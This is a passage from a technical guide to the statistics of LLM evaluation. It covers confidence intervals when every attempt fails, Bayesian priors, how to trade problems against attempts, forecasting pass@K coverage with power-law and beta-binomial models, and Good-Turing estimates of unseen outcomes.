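If c = 0, the estimator gives 0 for every k up to n, and the usual error bar doesn't show how uncertain that estimate is. Evaluators commonly calculate a 95% interval as r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed success rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this interval has zero width when r is 0 or 1.

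A more useful summary is the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the failures. Setting the probability of n straight failures, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper limit,

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n unless n is small. If p were above the limit, n straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Because pass@K always rises with p, the same limit carries over to any attempt budget K:

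pass@K ≤ 1 − (0.05^(1/n))^K = 1 − 0.05^(K/n).

| Failures so far | Limit on p | Limit on pass@10 | Limit on pass@100 | Limit on pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% |

When all n attempts have failed, the upper limit on pass@K depends only on the ratio of K to n. A hundred failures put a useful limit on the chance that the next attempt succeeds, but almost no limit on the chance of at least one success in the next hundred, just as 10,000 failures put almost no limit on the next 10,000 attempts. To bring the limit on pass@100 below 50%, an evaluator needs about 430 straight failures, and to bring it below 10%, about 2,800. Ruling out success within K attempts therefore takes many times more than K attempts.

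A problem that the model could never solve would produce the same row of the table as one with p just under the limit, so these limits are not forecasts. Software can give slightly different figures because many programs calculate a two-sided interval by default, which gives an upper limit of 3.6% after 100 failures.

The 95% guarantee holds for a problem that the evaluator picked before seeing the results. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, all with p = 0.03, and the evaluator makes 100 attempts at each. About five problems will go unsolved by chance. If the evaluator then calculates the limit for those five, it will be 2.95%, which is below the true p for all of them. Choosing the problems first and then making new attempts avoids this error, as Epoch AI did with its 100 additional GPT-5 runs on ten FrontierMath problems. Taken alone, those runs limit p to 3% on each problem.

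### Intervals from a few successes

With at least one success, an evaluator can put both a lower and an upper limit on p. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval does this by extending the reasoning used for zero successes. Its lower end is the value of p at which c or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the value at which c or fewer would.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported results from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One result was 3 successes in 10 runs and another was 6 in 10. The table gives 95% intervals for the success rate in both cases and for a model that fails all ten runs. The Wilson interval is an approximation that works well in small samples, and the last row uses a Bayesian method explained below.

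| Method | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% | 30% to 90% |
| Exact | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Bayesian with a uniform prior | 0.2% to 28% | 11% to 61% | 31% to 83% |

The exact intervals for 3 and 6 successes in ten runs overlap from 26% to 65%. Randomly splitting the 20 runs, nine of them successful, into two sets of ten would produce a difference of at least three successes 37% of the time. The two counts are therefore weak evidence of different success rates. Ten times as many runs would give a much narrower interval, such as 21% to 40% for 30 successes in 100.

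Even ten runs can be informative about a persistent attacker, though they leave the success rate of a single attempt very uncertain. If 3 of 10 runs succeed and p is at the bottom of the exact interval, pass@10 is still 50%, so it is hard to argue that ten attempts would probably fail. The unbiased estimate should also be reported with an interval. If 6 of 10 runs succeed, for example, only four fail, so every group of five includes a success and the estimated pass@5 is 100%. At the bottom of the exact interval, it would be 78%.

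Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions, where they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. In a safety evaluation, though, an interval that is slightly too wide is usually better than one that is too narrow. All of these methods assume that attempts don't influence one another, and the true uncertainty is larger when they do.

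### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian evaluator begins with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p is before any attempts. Updating the prior on the results of the n attempts gives a posterior distribution, which the evaluator can use to predict pass@K for any K, including K larger than n. The usual prior is Beta(a, b), because updating it requires only addition. After c successes and n − c failures, it becomes Beta(a + c, b + n − c).

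Beta(1,1) is the uniform prior, under which every value of p is equally plausible. After n failures, it gives a pass@K estimate of K/(n + 1 + K), which is 100/201, or about 0.50, when n = K = 100. Beta(0.1,1) puts much more weight on tiny values of p and gives 0.07 after the same 100 failures. The table also includes Beta(0.5,0.5), a common compromise.

| Prior | Prior chance that p is below 0.01 | Predicted pass@1 after 100 failures | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
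|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 1% | 1.0% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Beta(0.5,0.5) | 6% | 0.5% | 5% | 29% | 70% |
| Beta(0.1,1) | 63% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 7% | 21% |

More failures do not settle the disagreement. When n is large, the predicted pass@K is approximately

1 − (1 + K/n)^(−a),

so for K = n it is about 50% if a = 1 and 7% if a = 0.1, no matter how large n is. Two evaluators with these priors who watched a million failures would still disagree by a factor of seven about the next million attempts. One success changes this, because it adds 1 to a. If one of the hundred attempts succeeds, the two predictions of pass@100 become 75% and 53%.

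None of these priors allows for a problem that the model cannot solve at all. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that p is exactly 0, and otherwise uses Beta(1,1). After 100 failures, the probability that p is 0 rises to 99%, and the predicted pass@100 falls to 0.5%. Reasonable-sounding priors give forecasts from 0.5% to 50% for the same data. When every attempt has failed, a Bayesian forecast for a single problem should state its prior and include the result under at least one other prior. An evaluator with results from a whole benchmark can do better by estimating the prior from the other problems.

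In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate. They put a uniform prior on each question's success rate, so a question with c successes in n attempts gets an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2), and they average these estimates over the benchmark. Their method also handles graded results, such as partial credit, and gives an uncertainty interval without resampling the data. They advise against declaring one model better than another when the models' intervals overlap.

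With a uniform prior, the Bayesian method ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. Hariri and colleagues compared it with pass@k on four mathematics contests, using up to 80 attempts per question and defining the correct order as the order by average accuracy after all 80. On the contest BrUMO'25, the Bayesian ranking settled into its final order after an average of 27 attempts, while rankings by pass@k (for k of 2, 4 and 8) needed about 49 at best. The test therefore shows that pass@k is a noisy way to rank models by average accuracy, which is not its purpose. Two models can rank one way at pass@1 and the other way at pass@100, as models A and B did in the previous section, so an evaluator who cares about pass@100 would be wrong to rank them by average accuracy.

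The uniform prior is also unsuitable for forecasting pass@K. If a model failed all 80 attempts at every question, each question's posterior would imply a pass@100 of 100/181, which amounts to forecasting that the model would solve 55% of the benchmark with 100 attempts. Hariri and colleagues do not propose this use, but anyone who adopts their posterior might be tempted to try it.

They also tried priors based on an older version of a model. In simulations, a few attempts by the older version improved early rankings of the updated models, but too many made later rankings worse, because the old results outweighed the new ones.

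### Few attempts or few problems

In another simulation, Hariri and colleagues compared two imaginary models with average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. With 80 attempts per question, the estimates put the models in the right order 83.7% of the time, and reaching about 97% took 285 attempts. Even then, the ranking would apply only to those 30 questions, and the order might be reversed on a different set from the same source.

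Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of error by treating a benchmark's problems as a random sample from a much larger set. If an evaluator makes n attempts at each of M problems, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/n) / M,

where B is the variance of p between problems and W is the average of p(1 − p), the noise in a single attempt. More attempts reduce only the second term. More problems reduce both.

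In Miller's example, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per problem, two attempts cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and unlimited attempts would cut it by only two thirds. The next table applies the same example to a fixed total of 1,000 attempts. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

| Problems | Attempts at each | Standard error of the average score |
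|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 250 | 4 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 points |

The best way to estimate pass@1 with a fixed number of attempts is to try as many problems as possible once each. An evaluator who made 1,000 attempts at ten problems and treated the results as independent would report a standard error of 1.6 points, when the true figure is 9.2. Miller recommends calculating a score for each problem and taking the standard error across problems, which accounts for variation both between problems and between attempts at the same problem. The same procedure works for pass@k if each problem's score is its unbiased pass@k estimate, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the resulting interval is too narrow when there are few problems.

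If the question is about those particular problems, such as whether a model can prove certain Erdős conjectures, B does not matter and all the attempts should go to them.

Writing and checking a new problem also costs money. If it costs as much as r attempts, the best number of attempts per problem is √(rW/B). In Miller's example this is √(2r), which is ten when a new problem costs as much as 50 attempts.

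Estimating pass@k requires at least k attempts per problem, but when the total number of attempts is fixed, adding problems is often better than making more than k attempts on each. Suppose half the problems in a large set have a per-attempt success rate p of 0.01, the rest have p = 0, and the evaluator can make 10,000 attempts. An estimate of pass@100 from 100 problems with 100 attempts each has a standard error of 4.7 points. Using 50 problems with 200 attempts each raises it to 5.4 points. The difference is fairly small because the extra attempts make each problem's estimate much more precise. Using fewer problems with more attempts each would be better if every problem had the same p, but this is rarely true of benchmarks.

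When the answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, an evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities can read p directly, which removes the noise from attempts entirely. The formula then gives that problem's exact pass@k for any k, and the choice of problems is the only remaining source of error. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to remove this noise. On a true-or-false test, setting the temperature to zero turns a 60% chance of answering correctly into 100%, and a 40% chance into zero. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this triples B, from 1/12 to 1/4. The result also no longer describes the model at its original temperature.

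To compare two models, Miller advises giving both the same problems and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. The same problems tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation between problems cancels out. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no attempt noise, the variance of the estimated difference is half what it would be with separate sets of problems.

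The error from the choice of problems depends on where they come from as well as how many there are. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that contains many variants of each school word problem, built from a single template. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates.

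A standard formula from survey sampling predicts most of this increase. It multiplies the variance by

1 + (v − 1)ρ,

where v is the number of problems from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on problems from the same source. With v = 10 and ρ = 0.74, the variance is 7.7 times as large, so the 100 problems are worth about 13 from separate templates. The standard deviation should then be 2.8 times as large, whereas Qiu measured a ratio of 3.5. Allowing for the limited number of templates in the benchmark brought the prediction to 3.49.

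The source of a task matters less on SWE-bench Verified, whose software repair tasks come from 12 code repositories, because ρ there is only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories give only about as much precision as 26 chosen at random. An evaluator can estimate ρ from public results before running a new system. The results of ten earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new one to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories.

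After being widened to allow for shared sources, the usual 95% intervals contained the true pass@1 score on GSM-Symbolic 93% to 98% of the time. For pass@16 with ten templates, they contained the true score only 76% of the time. Qiu suggests that the pilot data may have been too limited to estimate ρ for pass@16, or that the simple formula leaves out something that matters more when k is above 1.

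## Forecasting coverage at larger attempt budgets

With n attempts per problem, the unbiased estimator works only up to k = n. A forecast beyond that point depends on the difficulty distribution, meaning how success probabilities vary across the benchmark's problems. The hardest problems matter most because they stay unsolved, but n attempts provide very little information about them. Forecasting methods differ mainly in what they assume about these problems.

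### How exponential curves add up to a power law

On any one problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. This falls exponentially, so if the first 100 attempts halve it, the next 100 halve it again. Benchmark averages usually improve much more slowly. They tend to follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining shortfall by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found both patterns in the same data, which Brown and colleagues had collected from Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. Each problem's curve was exponential, but the average followed a power law. (Strictly, the power law describes the negative logarithm of coverage, which nearly equals the unsolved share once coverage is high.)

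This happens because the problems differ in difficulty. One benchmark might have p = 0.1 for every problem, while another has p values that follow Beta(1,9), which also average 0.1 but include many harder problems. On the second benchmark, the first attempt fails on 9/10 of the problems, the second on 10/11 of those still unsolved, the third on 11/12 of the rest, and so on. Multiplying these fractions shows that exactly 9/(9 + k) of the problems remain unsolved after k attempts.

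| Attempts | Unsolved if every p is 0.1 | Unsolved under Beta(1,9) | Average p of the problems still unsolved under Beta(1,9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 47% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | effectively 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | effectively 0% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The last column shows why progress slows. Models solve the easier problems first, so the remaining ones are harder on average, and each new attempt is less likely to solve them.

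Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It uses the density of p, which is the curve whose area between two values gives the share of problems between them. If the density is close to C·p^(b−1) for small p, then for large k

unsolved share ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where C and b are positive constants and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For Beta(1,9), C is 9, b is 1 and Γ(1) is 1, so the theorem gives 9/k. At k = 100 that is 9%, close to the exact 8.3%. At k = 10 it is 90%, nearly twice the exact 47%, because the theorem holds only for large k.

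The theorem holds because k attempts solve nearly all the problems with p well above 1/k. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k, which is proportional to k^(−b) for this density. A small b means that the benchmark has many extremely hard problems. On MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b at 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.37 for the largest. Ten times as many attempts would then divide the negative logarithm of coverage by only 1.6 for the smallest model and 2.3 for the largest, compared with 10 when b = 1.

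They also prove the converse. If coverage follows a power law all the way to 100%, the density near zero must have this form, provided the distribution is well behaved and no share of the problems has p exactly 0. If every p is above some positive minimum, the average curve eventually becomes exponential too. In a safety dataset they examined, one model succeeded on every prompt within the attempt limit, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

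A new benchmark may not have a power-law tail. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the pattern may be common because benchmark designers choose problems with a range of difficulties, and because researchers find power laws interesting and are more likely to write about them. A real benchmark also has a limited number of problems, so once the model has solved all but the hardest one, the curve depends on that problem alone and becomes exponential, or stays flat if the problem is impossible.

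### Extending the curve by regression

The simplest forecasting method fits a curve to the coverage already measured and extends it. Brown and colleagues used an exponentiated power law, which in terms of positive constants a and b is

coverage ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b)).

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line, log(−log coverage) = log a − b·log k, so ordinary linear regression can estimate a and b.

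Brown and colleagues fitted this formula to curves they had already measured, so their results don't show how well it forecasts coverage. The fit was poor for some curves, most noticeably on the set of formal proofs. Even a reasonable fit can be inaccurate at the ends of the curve. For Pythia-160M on MATH, the constants that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated (a = 6.591 and b = 0.280) imply coverage of 0.14% with one attempt and 61% with 10,000. The measured figures were 0.27% and 57%.

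Kazdan and colleagues tested a simpler regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of coverage against the logarithm of k. This assumes that coverage is a power of k. The line has no upper limit, so many of its forecasts exceeded 100%, and the researchers had to cap them there. The exponentiated version's forecasts cannot exceed 100%, but they can still be wrong.

Both versions give wrong forecasts on the Beta(1,9) benchmark even when the data contain no noise. The table shows the results of fitting each line by least squares to the exact coverage for k = 1 to 10 and extending it.

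| | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True coverage | 91.7% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Straight line for log coverage | 291% | over 1,000% | over 1,000% |
| Exponentiated power law | 83% | 95% | 98.6% |

The first line passes 100% coverage at 23 attempts. The exponentiated power law looks better but still predicts that 4.9% of problems will be unsolved at 1,000 attempts, when the true figure is 0.9%. Both fail because the shape of a curve over its first ten points can differ from its shape at many attempts.

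Noise in real data causes two further problems. Regression treats the points on a coverage curve as independent measurements, but they all come from the same success counts. The points can therefore lie close to a line that is itself wrong, and the regression's usual error bars are much too narrow.

Ordinary least squares also weights every point equally, although on hard problems the estimates are much noisier at large k than at small k. An evaluator could give noisier points less weight, using the variance formula that *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives for every k up to n. This would not remove the correlation between the points or correct a curve of the wrong shape.

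### Fitting the difficulty distribution

Schaeffer and colleagues propose estimating the difficulty distribution first and calculating coverage from it:

coverage at k = 1 − average of (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution.

The forecast models the success rate on each problem, p, with a beta or similar distribution, rescaled so that the largest p can be less than 1. This matters for weak models, whose best success rate on any problem may be only 1% or 10%.

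A problem with no successes has an observed success rate of 0, where a beta density may be zero or infinite. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore divide the range of p into bins. With 100 attempts per problem, for example, they count the problems with no successes and choose a distribution that puts about that share of problems below p = 0.01, while also matching the numbers in the other bins. They do not try to distinguish values within the lowest bin, such as p = 0.001 and p = 0.005.

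To test this discretised fit, they simulated benchmarks with a known exponent b and estimated it from subsets of the problems and attempts. The relative error in b was about a tenth of the error from regression, which needed between 100 and 10,000 times as many attempts to do equally well. The fit still worked well when the simulated distribution had a different form from the fitted one. On real data, the two methods gave similar exponents for the Pythia models when using all the available attempts. This shows that the methods agree when data are plentiful, but it doesn't test a forecast from a small sample.

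Kazdan and colleagues extended the discretised fit to forecast coverage and found its forecasts consistently too low at large k. They attribute this to the bins, which made the method overestimate the number of very hard problems even in a simulation of 10,000 problems with evenly spread p and 100 attempts at each. The method also treats each observed success rate as if it were p. A problem with p = 0.02 has a 13% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, and would then go into the lowest bin with much harder problems.

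Their alternative is to fit the success counts directly. If p follows Beta(α, β), the probability of c successes in n attempts is

C(n, c) · B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose which attempts succeed and B is the beta function, a standard function that most statistical software can calculate. This is the beta-binomial distribution. It allows for both the spread of p and the luck in each count, so problems with no successes need no special treatment. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all the problems and finds the α and β that make the product largest, a procedure called maximum likelihood.

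The two benchmarks from the start of the section have the same average success rate but produce different patterns of counts, so we can use the fit to distinguish them. The next table shows these patterns for ten attempts per problem.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Share of problems if every p is 0.1 | Share of problems under Beta(1,9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 47% |
| 1 | 39% | 26% |
| 2 | 19% | 14% |
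| 3 or more | 7% | 12% |

Beta(1,9) produces more problems with no successes and more with at least three. An evaluator who sees this wider spread should expect coverage of about 92% after 100 attempts, rather than nearly 100%. Once the fit has supplied α and β, the forecast of the unsolved share after k attempts is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1),

which reduces to 9/(9 + k) for Beta(1,9).

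Kazdan and colleagues compared the methods using recorded attempts on MATH, CodeContests and a safety dataset. Each dataset had 100 to 200 problems, with 10,000 attempts per problem. They gave each method a small part of the data and compared its forecasts, for k up to 1,000, with the coverage calculated from all the attempts. In one comparison, the methods had 10,000 attempts in total, or 50 to 100 per problem, so the longest forecasts were for 10 to 20 times as many attempts per problem.

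The beta-binomial fit did as well as the other methods or better in almost every case. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of theirs, so its typical error was less than a third as large. But it also had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers directed more attempts to the harder problems only for this method. They acknowledge that, on these datasets, they could not easily tell how much this contributed to its results.

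A simulation separates the two effects. It had 64 problems with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only 256 attempts in total. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in forecasts of coverage at 1,000 attempts.

| Method | Same number of attempts at each problem | More attempts at harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Discretised beta | 17 points | 5 points |

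Most of the improvement comes from the fitting method, but the test is easy for the beta-binomial. A uniform distribution of p is Beta(1,1), so the assumed form is exactly right. True coverage is also about 99.9%, so any forecast near 100% will have a small error.

### Directing attempts to the hardest problems

After a few successes on a problem, an evaluator knows that the model will almost certainly solve it within 1,000 attempts. Whether the problem's p is 0.25 or 0.75 makes no practical difference to the forecast. Kazdan and colleagues therefore always make the next attempt on the problem with the fewest successes, and break ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts.

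For example, a set of 100 problems might contain 90 with p = 0.5 and ten with p = 0.001. An even split of 1,000 attempts gives each problem ten. Under the adaptive rule, the 90 easy problems need about two attempts each to produce a first success, or about 180 in total. The other 820 go to the ten hard problems, about 82 each. The gain is much smaller when most problems are hard, because few attempts are then saved on easy ones.

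As theoretical support, Kazdan and colleagues work out the best allocation for a simple estimator that puts each problem's observed success rate into the pass@k formula. If the evaluator somehow knew every p, the number of attempts at a problem should be proportional to

√(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)).

This is largest when p = 1/(2k), or 0.0005 for a forecast of pass@1,000. A problem with that p should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with p = 0.01, which 1,000 attempts would almost certainly solve. The formula also gives fewer attempts to problems with p far below 1/(2k), because 1,000 attempts would probably not solve them. The adaptive rule can't distinguish these problems from those with p near 1/(2k), because it uses only the failures. If some problems are impossible, they get all the remaining attempts once every other problem has been solved.

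Letting the results determine the number of attempts can bias forecasts that start from observed success rates. If an evaluator tries a problem with p = 0.1 until the first success, the observed rate averages 26%, because an early success stops the count while the rate is high. Unequal attempt counts also make regression difficult, because it needs the same number of attempts at every problem to calculate the points on its curve.

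The beta-binomial fit avoids this bias. Suppose the first success comes on the 50th attempt. The probability of 49 failures followed by a success is (1 − p)^49·p. If the evaluator had instead planned exactly 50 attempts, the probability of exactly one success would be 50 times as large, because the success could come on any of them. This factor doesn't depend on p, so it doesn't affect which α and β fit best. The same argument works for any rule that chooses the next problem using only the results so far.

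This validity depends on each attempt being a fresh draw with the same p, so it does not extend to an agent that reads its earlier failures before trying again. Even when this condition holds, the forecast can still be wrong. As the number of attempts at a fixed set of problems grows, the fit approaches the beta distribution that best matches their p values, but Kazdan and colleagues point out that this distribution's coverage may differ from the true coverage.

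### Sharing information between problems

A fitted difficulty distribution can also serve as the prior for each problem, replacing the arbitrary prior that an evaluator would otherwise need when every attempt at a problem has failed. This is called empirical Bayes. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) applies it to evaluations with few attempts per task.

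For a problem with c successes in n attempts, the chance that the next K attempts all fail is the same product as before, with α replaced by α + c and β by β + n − c. If the fitted prior is Beta(1,9), a problem with no successes in ten attempts has a 34% chance of at least one success in the next ten. With a uniform prior, the chance would be 48%. If one of the first ten attempts succeeded, the chance under the fitted prior is 58%.

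Adding up these probabilities gives a forecast for the particular problems in the benchmark. Suppose that 55 of 100 problems are unsolved after ten attempts each, although the fitted Beta(1,9) distribution implies about 47. Each of the 55 has a 17% chance of remaining unsolved after another 90 attempts, so about 9.6 should remain. An evaluator interested in these 100 problems should use that figure. The distribution alone gives 8.3, which is an estimate for 100 new problems from the same source.

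Verine and colleagues tested such estimators on three programming benchmarks, CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval. They also proposed a measure, ΔPass, to indicate when further sampling is likely to help, but cautioned that its meaning depends on how well the fitted prior approximates the true distribution. They found zero inflation, which adds an explicit share of tasks with p = 0, particularly informative where many tasks had success probabilities near zero.

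The prior can be a beta distribution for the success probability p or a normal distribution for its log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A tutorial for Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, describes both as ways to share information between items in repeated pass-or-fail trials. The two can fit the same counts about equally well and still give different forecasts at large K. Near p = 0, the beta density follows a power law, while the density implied by the normal distribution falls off faster than any power law, so it includes fewer extremely hard problems.

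Empirical Bayes also treats the fitted α and β as if they were known exactly, which makes its intervals too narrow. A full hierarchical model puts priors on α and β and carries their uncertainty into the forecast. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a hierarchical Bayesian model for error bars on a benchmark's pass@k and say it is unclear how best to construct an equivalent interval by conventional methods. But even a full hierarchical model measures uncertainty only within the family of distributions the evaluator chose.

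### Impossible problems and nearly impossible ones

Under any beta distribution, every problem has some chance of success, however small, so forecast coverage always approaches 100% as K grows. If some problems are impossible, the forecast will eventually be too high. Kazdan and colleagues show this with a simulated benchmark on which half the problems have p = 0.3 and the other half have p = 0, so true coverage can't exceed 50%. When every problem received the same number of attempts, the beta-binomial forecast for 1,000 attempts was too high and improved only slowly as the sampling budget grew.

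For example, after 100 attempts per problem on this benchmark, the best-fitting beta distribution is about Beta(0.19, 1.4), which implies coverage of about 72% at 1,000 attempts and 82% at 10,000. Computing a separate posterior for each problem would hardly change the forecast for 10,000 attempts, because the fitted prior still implies that most of the unsolved problems would eventually be solved. Kazdan and colleagues found that the adaptive rule brought the forecast for 1,000 attempts close to the true value much sooner, because it concentrates attempts on the unsolved half. But the forecast would still rise towards 100% as the number of attempts grows.

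Zero inflation removes the assumption that every problem is solvable. If z is the share of impossible problems, the forecast becomes

unsolved share = z + (1 − z) × average of (1 − p)^k over the solvable problems.

Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version of this model. It can fit the simulated benchmark very well because the counts fall into two clear groups, one at zero and the other around 30 successes in 100.

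A good fit does not show that the problems in the first group are impossible. If 50 of 100 problems had p = 0.0001 instead of 0, the model would still have a 61% chance of solving none of those 50 in 100 attempts each. Coverage at 10,000 attempts would then be 82%. The beta forecast would be very close to that, but by luck, since it would still be too high at 1,000 attempts, where true coverage would be 55%.

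No fitting method can overcome this limit. Suppose 20 of 100 problems are still unsolved after 100 attempts each, so that all 2,000 attempts on them have failed. The next table shows how likely that is for different values of p, and the coverage each value implies if the evaluator keeps sampling.

| True p of all 20 unsolved problems | Chance of 2,000 failures | Expected coverage after 1,000 more attempts at each | After 10,000 more | After 100,000 more |
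|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.00001 | 98% | 80% | 82% | 93% |
| 0.0001 | 82% | 82% | 93% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 14% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

If all 20 have p = 0.0001, the chance of seeing no success is 82%, so the results would usually be the same as if p = 0. With 10,000 more attempts at each problem, though, the model would be expected to solve about 13 of the 20 if p = 0.0001 and none if p = 0. The observed failures are only about 1.2 times as likely under p = 0, which is almost no evidence for it. The counts on the other 80 problems can distinguish the two cases only if the evaluator assumes that all 100 belong to one smooth distribution. A beta fit makes that assumption, and zero inflation relaxes it by allowing a separate group of problems with p = 0.

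More attempts at the unsolved problems would help. If all 20 have p = 0.0001, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts, or 1,500 per problem, to reduce the chance of no success to 5%. That is far fewer than the 200,000 needed to make 10,000 attempts at each. But if only five of the 20 had p = 0.0001 and the rest were impossible, there would still be a 47% chance that all 30,000 attempts fail, even though 10,000 more attempts at each problem would solve about three of the five on average.

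When a forecast reaches far beyond the attempts already made, an evaluator should therefore report two versions, one that assumes some problems are impossible for the model and one that doesn't. If the two differ greatly, the forecast depends mainly on an assumption that the evaluator cannot check against the data.

Other kinds of evidence can show that a model is able to solve a problem under different conditions. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, studied mathematics problems that models had failed in every sampled attempt. They made small changes to the models' internal activations, the numbers computed while producing an answer, and the models then answered some of the problems correctly. Always picking the most probable token, without changing the activations, solved at most 6% of the problems. This suggests that the problems a model fails in every attempt can be of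 quite different kinds. But changing the activations creates a different sampler, and Zhou and Rodolà say that their results do not show that the unmodified model would solve these problems in ordinary use.

The same limit affects the tests of the forecasting methods. With 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success probabilities below about 0.0001, so they could not test whether a forecast for a million attempts would be accurate. They note that AI developers need forecasts for budgets several orders of magnitude larger than the study's. Developers can also run far more attempts, and Kazdan and colleagues think that fitting a power law directly might work better with that much data.

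## Estimating outcomes that have not appeared

The forecasts in the previous section depend on choosing a family of distributions for the success probabilities. Unseen-species estimators assume that the draws are i.i.d. but assume nothing about the shape of the distribution. They use only how many outcomes appeared once, how many appeared twice, and so on. They also work when an evaluator is counting distinct items without a list of all the possible ones.

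Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 times to name a security flaw in a large program. The answers contain 200 distinct flaws, of which 40 appeared once, 15 twice, 8 three times, 5 four times and the rest more often. In the formulas below, n is the number of draws, F1 is the number of items seen once, F2 the number seen twice, and so on.

### The chance that the next outcome is new

The Good–Turing estimator of the missing mass is the share of draws that produced a singleton:

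missing mass ≈ F1/n.

Here it gives a 40/1,000, or 4%, chance that the next answer names a flaw not yet seen. Because the draws are i.i.d., each of the 1,000 answers was equally likely to come last. The last answer is new only if its flaw appears nowhere else in the sample, which is true of 40 of the answers.

Strictly, this estimates the chance that the 1,000th answer is new after 999 others, but the evaluator wants the chance that the 1,001st is new. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points here.

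McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* how Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Part of each Enigma key was a three-letter sequence that an operator picked from a book. Operators tended to pick some entries repeatedly, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence had been used before. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

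By the same reasoning, the total probability of all items seen r times is about (r + 1) times the number of items seen r + 1 times, divided by n. For the 40 singletons, this is 2 × 15/1,000, or 3% in total and 0.075% each. Their observed frequency of 0.1% each is too high on average because an item rarer than one in 1,000 is overrepresented in the sample if it appears at all.

Bias is a small part of the estimator's error, and most of it comes from chance. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, derives a formula for the mean squared error that is accurate for large n:

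(2F2/n + (F1/n)(1 − F1/n)) / n,

where F1 and F2 stand for expected counts. Putting in the observed counts gives a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, so the missing mass is probably between about 3% and 5%.

The mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is at most about 0.608/n for n draws. With 1,000 draws, the worst case is about 1,170 equally likely items, which gives a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Acharya, Bao and colleagues proved that no estimator can guarantee a mean squared error below about 0.570/n, so a better formula could lower the worst case by only about 6%. Wagner, Viswanath and Kulkarni proved in *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator* that the estimate converges on the true missing mass even when every item is so rare that it appears only a few times however large the sample grows. That is reassuring for evaluations of free-form text, where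 few outputs repeat.

A better formula can still help on distributions that are not the worst case. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, found an exact expression for the expected missing mass in terms of the expected counts:

F1/n − F2/C(n, 2) + F3/C(n, 3) − … ,

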